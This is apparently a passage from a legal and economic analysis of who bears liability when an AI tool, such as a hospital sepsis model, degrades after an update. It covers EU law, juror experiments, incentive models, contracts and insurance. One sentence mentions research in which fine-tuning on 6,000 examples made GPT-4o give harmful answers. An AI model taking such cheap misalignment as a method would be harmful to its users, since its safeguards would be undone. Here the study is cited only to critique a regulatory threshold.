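Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. A deployer also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The deployer then takes over the original developer's duties, though the developer must generally still supply information and technical access.

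Article 25 concerns regulatory duties, and the Product Liability Directive has a parallel rule for compensation. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it on the market or into service counts as its manufacturer. According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*, the exception is damage that comes from a part the modification did not affect. Unlike the rules on updates, this rule makes the deployer itself strictly liable. A public hospital might dispute whether the rule applies to it, because the directive defines putting a product into service as a commercial activity.

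The AI Act defines substantial modification as a change that the developer did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The Product Liability Directive uses the threshold in product safety law where one exists. Where there is none, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk.

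Some cases are fairly easy to classify. A hospital that picks an alert threshold within the range the developer planned for has not made a substantial modification. A hospital that starts using the sepsis tool to decide which patients can go home early has changed the tool's purpose. Retraining the model on the hospital's own patients is a harder case, and the answer may depend on what the developer wrote in its assessment. The more kinds of change a developer plans for, the less likely a deployer is to become the provider.

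It is also disputed whether a system can be substantially modified when nobody decides to change it. An AI agent may behave differently after months of storing memories and reacting to its surroundings. *AI Agents Under EU Law* treats the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification as unresolved, and reports that by early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance on changes in behaviour during use. Even if such a change counts as substantial, the hospital should not become the provider if it only used the agent as instructed, because Article 25 applies to a deployer that makes the modification itself.

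Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The test is predictable, but it measures the computing power used for a change rather than the change's effect. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o give harmful answers by training it on 6,000 examples, which would take far less computing power than the threshold.

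The substantial modification rule can also discourage deployers from dealing with faults themselves. A hospital that retrains a model while waiting for a repair can become strictly liable for the result, a risk it would avoid by doing nothing. Legislators could reduce this problem by stating that temporary containment is not a substantial modification, at least if the hospital tells the developer what it has done.

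### The hospital example, date by date

Suppose the five hospitals that pool their data receive the faulty update on 1 March 2027. The statistical alarm on 26 April gives both sides notice and starts a 30-day repair window. The repair doesn't arrive until 30 June. The hospitals have to install it themselves and don't do so until 28 July. They do nothing to contain the fault in the meantime.

The table compares three possible rules. Under full transfer, the hospital becomes liable instead of the developer as soon as the window closes. Under shared liability, both are liable from that point, and the patient can recover the whole loss from either. Under no transfer, the developer remains liable throughout. Under all three, the patient could also sue the hospital for its own negligence.

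| Period in 2027 | What is happening | Extra patients missed | Full transfer | Shared liability | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March to 25 April | Nobody has noticed the fault | About 8 | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| 26 April to 26 May | The repair window is open | About 4 | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| 27 May to 29 June | The repair is missing | About 5 | Hospital | Both | Developer |
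| 30 June to 13 July | The hospitals have two weeks to test and install the repair | About 2 | Hospital | Both | Developer |
| 14 to 27 July | The hospitals are ignoring the repair | About 2 | Hospital | Both | Developer |

Full transfer makes the hospital equally liable for all harm after 26 May, whether it has no repair to install, as in June, or has had one for weeks, as in late July. Without any transfer, the developer is liable even in late July for harm to patients whom the hospital could have protected.

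Shared liability fits the facts better because the final split between the developer and the hospital can change without affecting the patient's claim. The developer should bear most of the cost in June, because only it could make the repair, and the hospital should bear nearly all of it from 14 July. If the hospital had contained the fault properly, it should owe nothing for the weeks before the repair arrived.

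Full transfer and shared liability both need a rule for patients whose illness spans the deadline. If the tool misses a patient on 26 May and the patient dies on 28 May, liability falls on the hospital if the date of death counts, and on the developer if the date of the error does. The date of the error is the better choice, because the hospital could not have prevented the death by switching off the tool two days later.

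European countries could not adopt full transfer for injuries covered by the Product Liability Directive, because Article 15 prohibits contracts and national laws from reducing the developer's liability to the injured person. A hospital and a developer could still agree between themselves on who bears the final cost.

### What the patient can lose

A transfer can leave the patient with a weaker claim, even if both companies can afford to pay. The directive's strict liability does not cover a hospital that only uses the tool, so the patient has to prove negligence unless the transfer itself makes the hospital strictly liable.

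That may be impossible if the hospital behaved sensibly. Suppose staff working without the tool would miss 4% of patients with sepsis. In a year, the example hospital would miss 40 patients without the tool and 20 with the faulty version. Keeping the tool on is then probably reasonable, so a patient missed in June could not show that the hospital was careless to keep using it. Since the developer would no longer be liable, the patient would receive nothing, even though a properly repaired tool would have missed only 10 patients.

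The patient would also lose the directive's presumption of causation and its rules on handing over evidence. Without the presumption, the even chance that the update caused a particular miss would not be enough to prove causation.

A National Health Service trust's duty to its patients is non-delegable, so patients in English hospitals might be better protected than someone injured by a company's faulty warehouse robot, who might have no equivalent claim.

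A legislator could solve the problem of proof by making the hospital strictly liable after the transfer. But the hospital would then pay for the consequences of a reasonable decision, and might switch the tool off to avoid the risk. In this example, switching it off would increase missed patients from 20 to 40 a year. Keeping the developer strictly liable, and adding the hospital only if it was careless, protects patients without penalising the hospital for making the better choice.

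### Blaming the nearest operator

A broader objection is that liability tends to fall on whoever was closest to the accident. The anthropologist Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "liability sink" for an operator who takes the blame for AI outputs they did not create and may not understand.

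One of their two case studies is the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, who was hit by an Uber test car that was driving itself with a safety driver on board. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver had been watching a phone, so the blame had some basis. But an accident investigation also criticised Uber's safety culture, and the criminal case dealt only with the driver. London's new robotaxi drivers are in a similar position, since they must stay ready to take over from the software throughout the journey.

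A nurse who uses the sepsis tool is even less able to prevent harm, because nurses cannot tell from a single missed patient that the miss rate has doubled. In a scheme that holds the deployer liable, "deployer" must therefore mean the hospital as an organisation. Otherwise the hospital could respond to a lapsed deadline by telling nurses to "use the tool with care" and blaming them for the next missed patient.

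The objection also has some force for the hospital itself, which can neither inspect the model nor repair it. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, offer a useful test for whether a duty is appropriate:

- The duty is clear.
- It suits the context, and the effort is in proportion to the risk.
- The person or organisation can carry it out with the abilities and support available.
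- It does not conflict with their other duties.

A duty to repair the tool fails this test because the hospital cannot carry it out. A duty to review confirmed diagnoses and contain a known fault can meet it if the hospital has enough staff and the developer sends clear notices. A duty to suspend the tool whenever a deadline passes is more doubtful because it may conflict with the hospital's duty to give patients the best care available.

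Ryan and colleagues suggest listing everyone's safety tasks early in the system's life. This exposes gaps and conflicts before an accident and gives people who did their job properly evidence that they did. Their other case study applies the method to an AI system that helps doctors predict complications in patients with type 2 diabetes. The method should help, but its value depends on who writes the list. A developer with more bargaining power could assign the hospital tasks it cannot perform, and the hospital would then look responsible on paper for failing to perform them.

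Ryan and colleagues also reject the view that leaving no one responsible for some harm can be good because it avoids unfair blame. One of their reasons is that people would learn less from accidents. A more immediate problem for the patient is that someone still has to pay for treatment and lost earnings. Strict liability partly solves this because it does not depend on blame.

### How mock jurors divide the blame

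In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues reported an experiment on how people assign fault when generative AI is involved. They recruited 199 people online in the United States to act as jurors. Each person judged two of four written cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

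The study uses "deployer" for the company that offers the AI system to others, and "user" for the person who gives it instructions. For the sepsis tool, these roles correspond to the developer and the hospital. The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI company, the user and the AI system itself.
2. They learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and then divided the fault again among the other three.
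3. They learned some legal rules and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed how much each party would have to pay.

In the first phase, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. They did so more often when the AI company had contributed to the harm. People who thought AI systems had feelings or self-control were, at most, slightly more likely to blame them.

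The second phase showed how participants reassigned that fault. Suppose a participant gives the victim 10%, the AI company 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%. If the company is responsible for its system, its share should rise to 55% and the others should stay the same. One participant did this. Another changed the shares to 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, so the company's share fell and the victim's more than doubled.

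The researchers call such a shift "blame leakage" and measured it against two standards. Under the stricter one, the AI company should absorb the system's whole share of the blame. Under the looser one, everyone's share may grow in proportion.

| Who received extra blame | Company should absorb it all (97 responses) | Shares may grow in proportion (95 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 23 | 10 |
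| User only | 31 | 13 |
| Victim and user | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 71 (73%) | 26 (27%) |

The 27% figure is probably the better guide to unfair blame, because the 73% figure includes people who scaled up their original answers proportionally, which is how American courts often divide a bankrupt defendant's share. But even 27% could be too high, because some people would have changed their answers anyway, and the study had no comparison group that answered twice without learning about the AI system's legal status.

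Users received extra blame in 48 of 97 responses under the stricter standard and 16 of 95 under the looser one, which gives some support to the objection about the nearest operator. These results may not apply to hospitals, because the users in the study were individuals, not large organisations with lawyers, and the participants answered alone online instead of deliberating as a jury. The study also did not examine how liability is split between an AI company and the separate developer of its model, on the grounds that the two can settle this by contract.

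The third phase tested whether jurors adjust the facts to reach the result they want. Some American rules have sharp thresholds. Under one, a victim who is 50% to blame may receive nothing, while one who is 49% to blame receives about half the loss. After learning this rule, one participant lowered the victim's share of the blame from 50% to 49% but gave the same reasons as before. Only 10 of 258 responses crossed a threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. None of the four rules tested had a clear effect on its own, but the pooled results showed an increase of 3.9 percentage points in findings that favoured the victim.

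Nguyen and colleagues conclude that American states could make negligent AI companies and users jointly and severally liable, with little risk that jurors would blame a faultless company because it has money. Nevada and Oregon usually limit each defendant to its own share but already impose joint and several liability for some kinds of pollution. The proposal would help victims when blame shifts from the AI company to a user who cannot pay. It would not help when blame shifts to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 responses, because the victim's share of the blame still reduces the compensation.

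Colorado's new AI law instead divides liability for discrimination claims between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The difference matters most when one company cannot pay. Suppose a court values an injury at $100,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to a bankrupt developer and 40% to a deployer. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full $100,000 from the deployer. If each company owes only its own share, the victim receives $40,000.

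## Incentives, contracts and insurance

Dividing a loss fairly between a developer and a deployer does not guarantee that either will fix the fault. A company compares the cost of a repair with the cost of doing nothing, and a badly designed deadline can make doing nothing cheaper.

### A fault that is cheaper to ignore

Suppose an AI tool develops a fault on the first day of a 365-day contract. The figures are invented:

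- The fault causes €3,000 of expected harm to outsiders on each day of use.
- Using the tool is worth €1,000 a day to the deployer.
- A repair takes 20 days and costs the developer €40,000.

Both companies know about the fault from the start, courts award full compensation, and the developer's fees stay the same whatever happens. The best response is to suspend the tool at once and repair it. The 20 days of lost use cost €20,000 and the repair costs €40,000, for a total of €60,000.

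Suppose the law instead shifts liability from the developer to the deployer after day 30. If the developer repairs the tool immediately while the deployer keeps using it, the developer pays €40,000 for the repair and €60,000 for 20 days of harm, a total of €100,000. If it does nothing, it pays only €90,000 for 30 days of harm, so it does nothing. On day 30 the deployer stops using the tool, because it would otherwise pay €3,000 a day for harm from a tool worth €1,000 a day. The total loss is €425,000, made up of €90,000 of harm and €335,000 for 335 days of lost use.

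The release works like a cap on the developer's liability. With a window of D days, doing nothing costs the developer €3,000 × D, so a repair is cheaper only if

3,000 × D > 40,000 + 3,000 × 20

which means a window of at least 34 days. A shorter deadline, which sounds stricter, makes the developer less likely to repair the tool because it brings the release forward.

| Rule | Deployer | Developer | Total loss |
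|---|---|---|---|
| Developer released after day 30 | Stops on day 30 | Does nothing | €425,000 |
| Equal shares after day 30 | Stops on day 30 | Does nothing | €425,000 |
| Deployer liable from the first day | Stops at once | Does nothing | €365,000 |
| Developer liable until the repair works | Keeps using the tool | Repairs at once | €100,000 |
| Developer liable until the repair works, can suspend the tool, and pays for lost use | Loses 20 days of use, with compensation | Suspends and repairs at once | €60,000 |

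Splitting liability equally doesn't prompt a repair, because the deployer's share of €1,500 a day is still more than the tool is worth to it. The deployer stops using the tool on day 30, which also ends the developer's liability. If the deployer's share is less than a third, it keeps using the tool, and the developer makes the repair to avoid paying the rest. Shared liability therefore needs to fall mostly on the developer until the repair is made.

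The last rule in the table reaches the €60,000 minimum because the developer bears every cost that its decision affects. Both parts of the rule are necessary. If the developer could suspend the tool without paying for lost use, it would switch the tool off and never repair it. Ordinary subscription fees can serve the same purpose as that payment if they stop during a suspension. Any fee above about €116 a day would make the repair worthwhile, since the developer would recover its €40,000 over the remaining 345 days.

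### Bargaining around the rule

The two companies could also agree on a better response than the one the rule leads to. Under the 30-day release, suspending and repairing at once would save them a combined €365,000. If they split this saving equally, the deployer pays the developer €132,500 for a repair that costs €40,000. The developer ends up €92,500 better off than if the fault had never occurred, which weakens its incentive to test the next update carefully.

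If the developer is liable until the repair works, the developer pays the deployer instead. It offers between €20,000 and €60,000 for the deployer to stop using the tool for 20 days, and the total loss is again €60,000. This is an example of the Coase theorem, under which parties who can bargain easily reach the cheapest outcome whatever the liability rule, and the rule only determines who pays.

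Bargaining is rarely that easy. A developer with 100 customers would have to negotiate with each of them, and only the developer knows what the repair costs. The injured outsiders take no part, so their interests count only as far as a company expects to compensate them, and many injured people never sue. If only a quarter of the harm leads to compensation, a fully liable deployer pays €750 a day. That is less than the tool is worth to it, so it keeps using the tool even though the tool does three times as much harm as good. A developer that is liable until the repair works would still repair the tool, because the repair would cost €55,000 and a year without it would cost about €274,000 in compensation.

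### Who checks the system, and who improves it

In the worked example, the tool's quality is fixed. De Chiara and colleagues ask how liability affects two earlier decisions: how much a developer invests in accuracy, and whether the operator (the deployer, here a professional such as a doctor) checks the system's recommendations.

In the model, a doctor decides whether to perform a risky treatment. It brings a benefit V, but with probability q the patient's condition is unsuitable and the treatment causes harm H, which is greater than V, and some damage to the doctor's reputation. An AI system gives a recommendation, which rests on sound information with probability ρ. Otherwise it is a hallucination, no better than a coin toss, so overall it is right with probability (1 + ρ) ÷ 2. The doctor can pay a cost k to check the recommendation, which exposes a hallucination with probability m. The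 developer can pay to raise ρ above a publicly known baseline, but the doctor cannot see whether it has done so.

If the operator is liable, the doctor bears the full cost of a bad decision and so checks whenever checking is worthwhile. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, since it pays for no harm and customers won't pay more for an improvement they cannot see. If the developer is liable, it does invest. A patient comes to harm when the condition is unsuitable, the system hallucinates and the coin toss favours treatment, so without checks the expected compensation is

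q × (1 − ρ) × ½ × H.

The doctor, however, has less reason to check, because the developer will pay for a mistake. Operator liability can therefore be the better rule only if it makes the operator check, since otherwise it gives up the developer's investment for no benefit.

The better liability rule can change as the technology improves. For one graph, De Chiara and colleagues set V = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3 and the doctor's reputational loss at 4, with a check that costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. By the model's formulas, operator liability is better when baseline accuracy is between about 14% and 65%. Below that range, nobody uses the system. Above it, developer liability is better because the accuracy it adds is worth more than the checks it discourages.

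"Better" here means a larger total benefit after subtracting harm, so the better rule can still lead to more injuries. At a baseline of 80%, developer liability is better by the same formulas, even though patients are harmed in about 1.6% of cases, compared with 0.6% under operator liability. A doctor who checks prevents more injuries but spends resources on checking and cancels some treatments that would have gone well. A legislator who cares more about injuries than missed benefits could reasonably keep operator liability for longer.

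Better checking can also make the system worse. If doctors catch 80% of hallucinations, each improvement in accuracy saves a liable developer only a fifth as much compensation as it would if they caught none, so the developer may invest less in accuracy than it should.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule that makes the operator liable if it did not check the system's recommendation and the developer liable if it did. This resembles a lifecycle scheme that protects a deployer as long as it monitors. Operators check more under this rule, but some of that checking is done only to shift liability. The rule fails once the system is so accurate that operators stop checking, because the developer then escapes liability and has no reason to improve the system further. It also works only if the operator can prove in court that it checked.

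The model assumes one developer, no changes after purchase, and companies that can always pay. It also fits the sepsis tool badly, because a doctor can question a recommendation to operate, but there is no alert to question when the tool misses a patient. With the numbers above, checking is never worthwhile if it exposes fewer than about 11% of errors, and a nurse looking at one screen may well expose fewer. The model does not cover the separate task of monitoring the hospital's overall miss rate.

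In one extension of the model, everyone can see how accurate the system is. Operator liability then gives the best results, because customers pay for improvements and still check the system's output. Independent tests and published error rates would therefore make it easier to justify giving deployers more responsibility.

### Sharing the cost of a patch

Some software repairs work only once the customer installs them, and customers put this off because testing and installing a patch costs money. Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang (2008), in *Security Patch Management*, modelled a vendor that releases patches and a firm that installs them, each on its own schedule. The total cost is lowest when the two schedules match. Having the vendor pay part of the firm's patching costs can align the schedules, but making the vendor liable for damage cannot do so by itself.

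Suppose a hospital runs its own copy of the sepsis tool. The developer releases updates every month, but the hospital tests them only once a quarter because each test costs €9,000. A repair that arrives just after a test goes untested for almost three months. Subsidising most of the cost of each test could shorten that delay, but greater liability for the developer would not.

*A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* also finds that liability for losses is often inefficient, because the vendor raises its price to restrict use and limit its exposure. It recommends sharing patching costs where there is a high risk of "zero-day" attacks, which exploit a flaw before a patch exists, and security standards where that risk is low. *The effect of liability and patch release on software security* (2011) adds that releasing patches can improve welfare if customers can install them cheaply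 or the vendor can develop them cheaply. How well liability works depends on how much losses vary between customers.

A hosted AI tool meets the first of those conditions, since its customers install nothing. But these studies mainly concern customers' own losses. When a hospital delays a repair, its patients are the ones hurt, so sharing the cost of testing can usefully supplement a patient's claim but can't replace it.

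### When stopping costs more than the fault

In the worked example, the deployer should stop using the tool because each day of use causes €3,000 of harm and is worth only €1,000. Suspending the tool can be the worse choice when the fault is smaller. If the fault caused €800 of harm a day, keeping the tool running during the repair would cost €56,000, while suspending it would cost €60,000.

As deVadoss showed, switching to human staff pays off only if the extra cost per case (f, measured in failures) is smaller than the drop in the failure rate. This leaves little margin when the fault is moderate. In one simulation, the system's failure rate rose from 2% to 8%, while staff failed 1% of the time. Monitoring and switching cut the average number of failures from 100 to 84, but switching increased the total loss once f exceeded about 0.07. At f = 0.2, the total loss was 130, compared with 100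 for leaving the system running.

To keep regulators from treating every such switch as an improvement, deVadoss proposes that deployers disclose the cost of their fallback and that incident records include the number of cases the fallback handled. Without these figures, regulators may not be able to tell whether reported incidents fell only because companies switched off useful systems.

Liability can distort the decision in the same way. Suppose staff working without the tool would cause €2,500 of harm a day through reasonable mistakes for which nobody is liable. Stopping then prevents only €500 of harm a day and costs €1,000 in lost use. But a deployer that is strictly liable for the tool's mistakes will still stop, because doing so saves it €3,000 a day in damages.

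### What the contracts say

Standard contracts mostly shift the cost of errors towards the customer. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools. The developers generally give users rights in the generated code and make them responsible for checking it. OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate the output's accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's consumer terms supply the service "as is" and limit the company's total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater.

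Some contracts also include an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. Replit's terms require users to indemnify Replit for losses from their use of the platform, and Cursor and JetBrains have narrower versions of this requirement. OpenAI instead gives its enterprise customers some indemnity against claims about output. Customers lose this protection if they disabled or ignored the relevant citation, filtering or safety features, and it does not cover beta services.

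Most of these terms cover a programmer's subscription. A hospital would normally negotiate its own contract, but the terms indicate where negotiations start. If a hospital indemnified the developer of its sepsis tool against patients' claims, the developer would face the same incentives as under the rule that makes the deployer liable from the first day. European law stops a contract from reducing what the developer owes the patient, but it lets the hospital and the developer shift the final cost between them. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would cancel any indemnity that covers a developer.

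Contracts that require the user to check the output rarely provide a way to prove that the user did. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared the terms for coding agents with the products' own documentation. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating every suggestion, but its documentation describes a product that can evaluate and approve a proposed code change using criteria the user set once. The platform stores the same kind of approval whether a person or the software judged the change. In the documents they collected, Farrag and Saber found no record that would show a user had done the check.

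This is a serious problem for the conditional rule in De Chiara and colleagues' model, which depends on such proof. Farrag and Saber's evidence has limits. Later readers refuted five of their eight original claims that something was missing from the documentation, and they studied what companies publish, not what programmers do.

GitHub's terms require individual users to review, test and validate AI output before using it. The three enterprise documents that Farrag and Saber searched do not explicitly impose this duty on enterprise customers, although the general law may still do so.

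Few of these terms deal directly with a system that changes after the sale. Gartner's *AI Model Updates* (2026) advises technology companies to fill this gap in their own favour. It recommends contracts that describe behavioural drift as a natural characteristic of AI rather than a breach of warranty. It also suggests capping losses from drift and making customers responsible for checking high-risk outcomes.

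Under such a contract, the hospital could not complain that the sepsis tool's miss rate had doubled. AI systems do change, but a developer chooses when to release an update and can test it first. The cap would also weaken the developer's incentive to repair the tool. In the worked example, if the developer's liability for harm were capped below €100,000, doing nothing would again be cheaper than repairing the tool.

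### Retirement notices and performance warranties

A developer that remains liable for as long as a tool runs can also escape liability by retiring it. In the worked example, if no notice were required, the developer would retire the tool on the first day and save €100,000. If it had to keep the tool running for another 90 days, it would pay €270,000 for harm, so the repair would be cheaper. A notice period therefore makes abandoning a faulty product more expensive, and it also gives customers time to find a replacement.

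Current notice periods may be too short for careful testing. OpenAI and Mistral gave three months' notice, and in that time the example hospital sees too few patients with sepsis to show that a replacement misses less than 1% of them. The hospital could test on stored records if it had access to the new version early enough. The contract should therefore guarantee a period in which both versions run side by side, because a retirement date alone does not guarantee that access.

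A performance warranty is a promise that the tool will meet a stated standard. To be workable, it has to allow for chance. If the developer promised that the tool would miss no more than ten of the hospital's 1,000 sepsis patients a year, the developer would break that promise in about 42% of years even if the tool's underlying miss rate stayed at 1%. If the warranty instead paid out at 16 missed patients, a tool with a 1% miss rate would trigger a payout by chance in about 5% of years, and one with a 2% miss rate would trigger it in about 85%.

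The contract also needs to say what happens next. For the hospital, the most useful remedies would be:

- a suspension of fees while the tool is out of use
- payment for the extra staff the hospital needs in the meantime
- a return to the previous version until the repair works
- an indemnity for patients' claims that result from the developer's own updates.

A single hospital might not have the bargaining power to obtain all of these promises, but a group of hospitals buying together might. The developer would raise its price in return. That is acceptable if the price reflects the risk, because hospitals could then compare a cheap tool with no promises and a more expensive one with a warranty.

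### What insurers cover and exclude

A developer can insure the guarantee it gives customers about its AI system's performance. Munich Re has sold this cover, called aiSure, since 2018. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists aiSure and the products of Armilla, an insurance agency, as the most visible cover for model drift. If the customer is a hospital, the guarantee would probably compensate the hospital and not an injured patient, whose claim would need separate liability cover.

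Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. The insurers' public materials addressed 461 of the 1,430 combinations. About 53% of these were claims to cover the threat, 20% were exclusions, and the rest were "silent", meaning that the policy neither clearly covered nor excluded the threat. The study counted marketing statements such as "covers hallucination" as cover, so 53% is an upper bound on the share that the policies actually cover.

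Other insurers are withdrawing coverage for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. A conventional sepsis model might fall outside Verisk's exclusions because it does not generate text or images, but it would be harder to argue that it falls outside an exclusion for any use of AI.

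Older policies that do not mention AI may still cover losses involving it. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* advises companies to treat AI as multiplying familiar risks, so that negligent advice or bodily injury remains an ordinary claim. But PropertyCasualty360's *Umbrella and excess liability challenges in the era of autonomous tech* (2026) describes general liability coverage for AI risks, including model drift, as increasingly fragmented. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing definitions as well as adding obvious exclusions, which can leave a company with a loss that none of its policies covers. A hospital should ask its insurer in writing whether it would pay if a patient were injured after an update to the AI tool.

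### Many claims from one update

Leung and colleagues rate model drift as insurable, partly because they treat one customer's loss as independent of another's. That assumption is reasonable if each hospital's patients change separately, but doubtful when a developer updates a hosted tool, because the update reaches every customer at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 hospitals, and each has a 2% chance each year of a €1 million claim for a faulty AI tool. The expected cost is €2 million a year. If the hospitals use unrelated tools, the chance of seven or more claims in the same year is less than one in 200. If they all use the same hosted tool, there is a 2% chance each year of 100 claims at once, costing €100 million.

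Leung and colleagues recognised this problem for general-purpose models and found no insurance product that covers such correlated losses across many insurers' customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies' models account for more than 80% of deployments, and recommends that insurers exclude losses from failures of these upstream models for now. If the sepsis tool runs on one of these models and an update to the model doubles the tool's miss rate, the hospital's and the tool developer's policies could both exclude the loss.

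Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, and several co-authors work for other insurers, so they have a commercial interest in the market the report describes. However, the report recommends this exclusion even though many potential customers want their insurer to cover this risk.

### Insurance as a repair deadline

Insurance can weaken the incentive to repair. Suppose the developer in the worked example is liable until the repair works, but has a policy that pays for all harm above the first €20,000. Repairing the tool then costs the developer €60,000, while doing nothing costs €20,000.

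Insurers can adjust the premium when a system's miss rate changes. Trout and colleagues suggest multiplying the likely size of a claim by its probability and the amount of use, then adjusting for the system, the sector, the risk of correlated losses and the insurer's profit. Suppose one missed sepsis patient in ten brings a claim of €300,000. At a miss rate of 1%, the example hospital misses ten patients a year, so the expected loss is €300,000. If the other adjustments add 50% and the profit margin is 10%, the premium is €300,000 × 1.5 ÷ 0.9, or €500,000. At a miss rate of 2%, it is €1 million. The premium works as an incentive only if the insurer learns that the miss rate has changed, so Trout and colleagues want quarterly performance tests and data from model developers on which version each customer uses.

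They also propose audits in two rounds, with time for repairs in between. A company that fixes the problems keeps its cover on the same terms. Otherwise it pays more or may be unable to renew. This is close to a repair window, and it gives the company a reason to make the repairs. In the worked example, a liability transfer rewards a developer for missing the deadline. If the developer's insurance ended on day 30 instead, doing nothing for the rest of the year would cost it more than €1 million.

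Ending the cover could leave injured people without compensation if the developer cannot pay. An insurer could avoid this by continuing to pay victims and recovering the money from the developer, as British motor insurers can when someone ignores a safety-critical update. The insurer could also pay for the repair, since its €40,000 cost is less than the harm from two weeks of use.

Evidence that insurers improve safety comes mainly from cyber insurance, and it is mixed. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But companies that buy insurance may already have been more careful, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that most scholars doubt cyber insurers have done much to improve security. Early cyber policies relied on questionnaires that soon went out of date.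 An insurer that tests an AI system only when it sells the policy would have the same problem after the system's next update.
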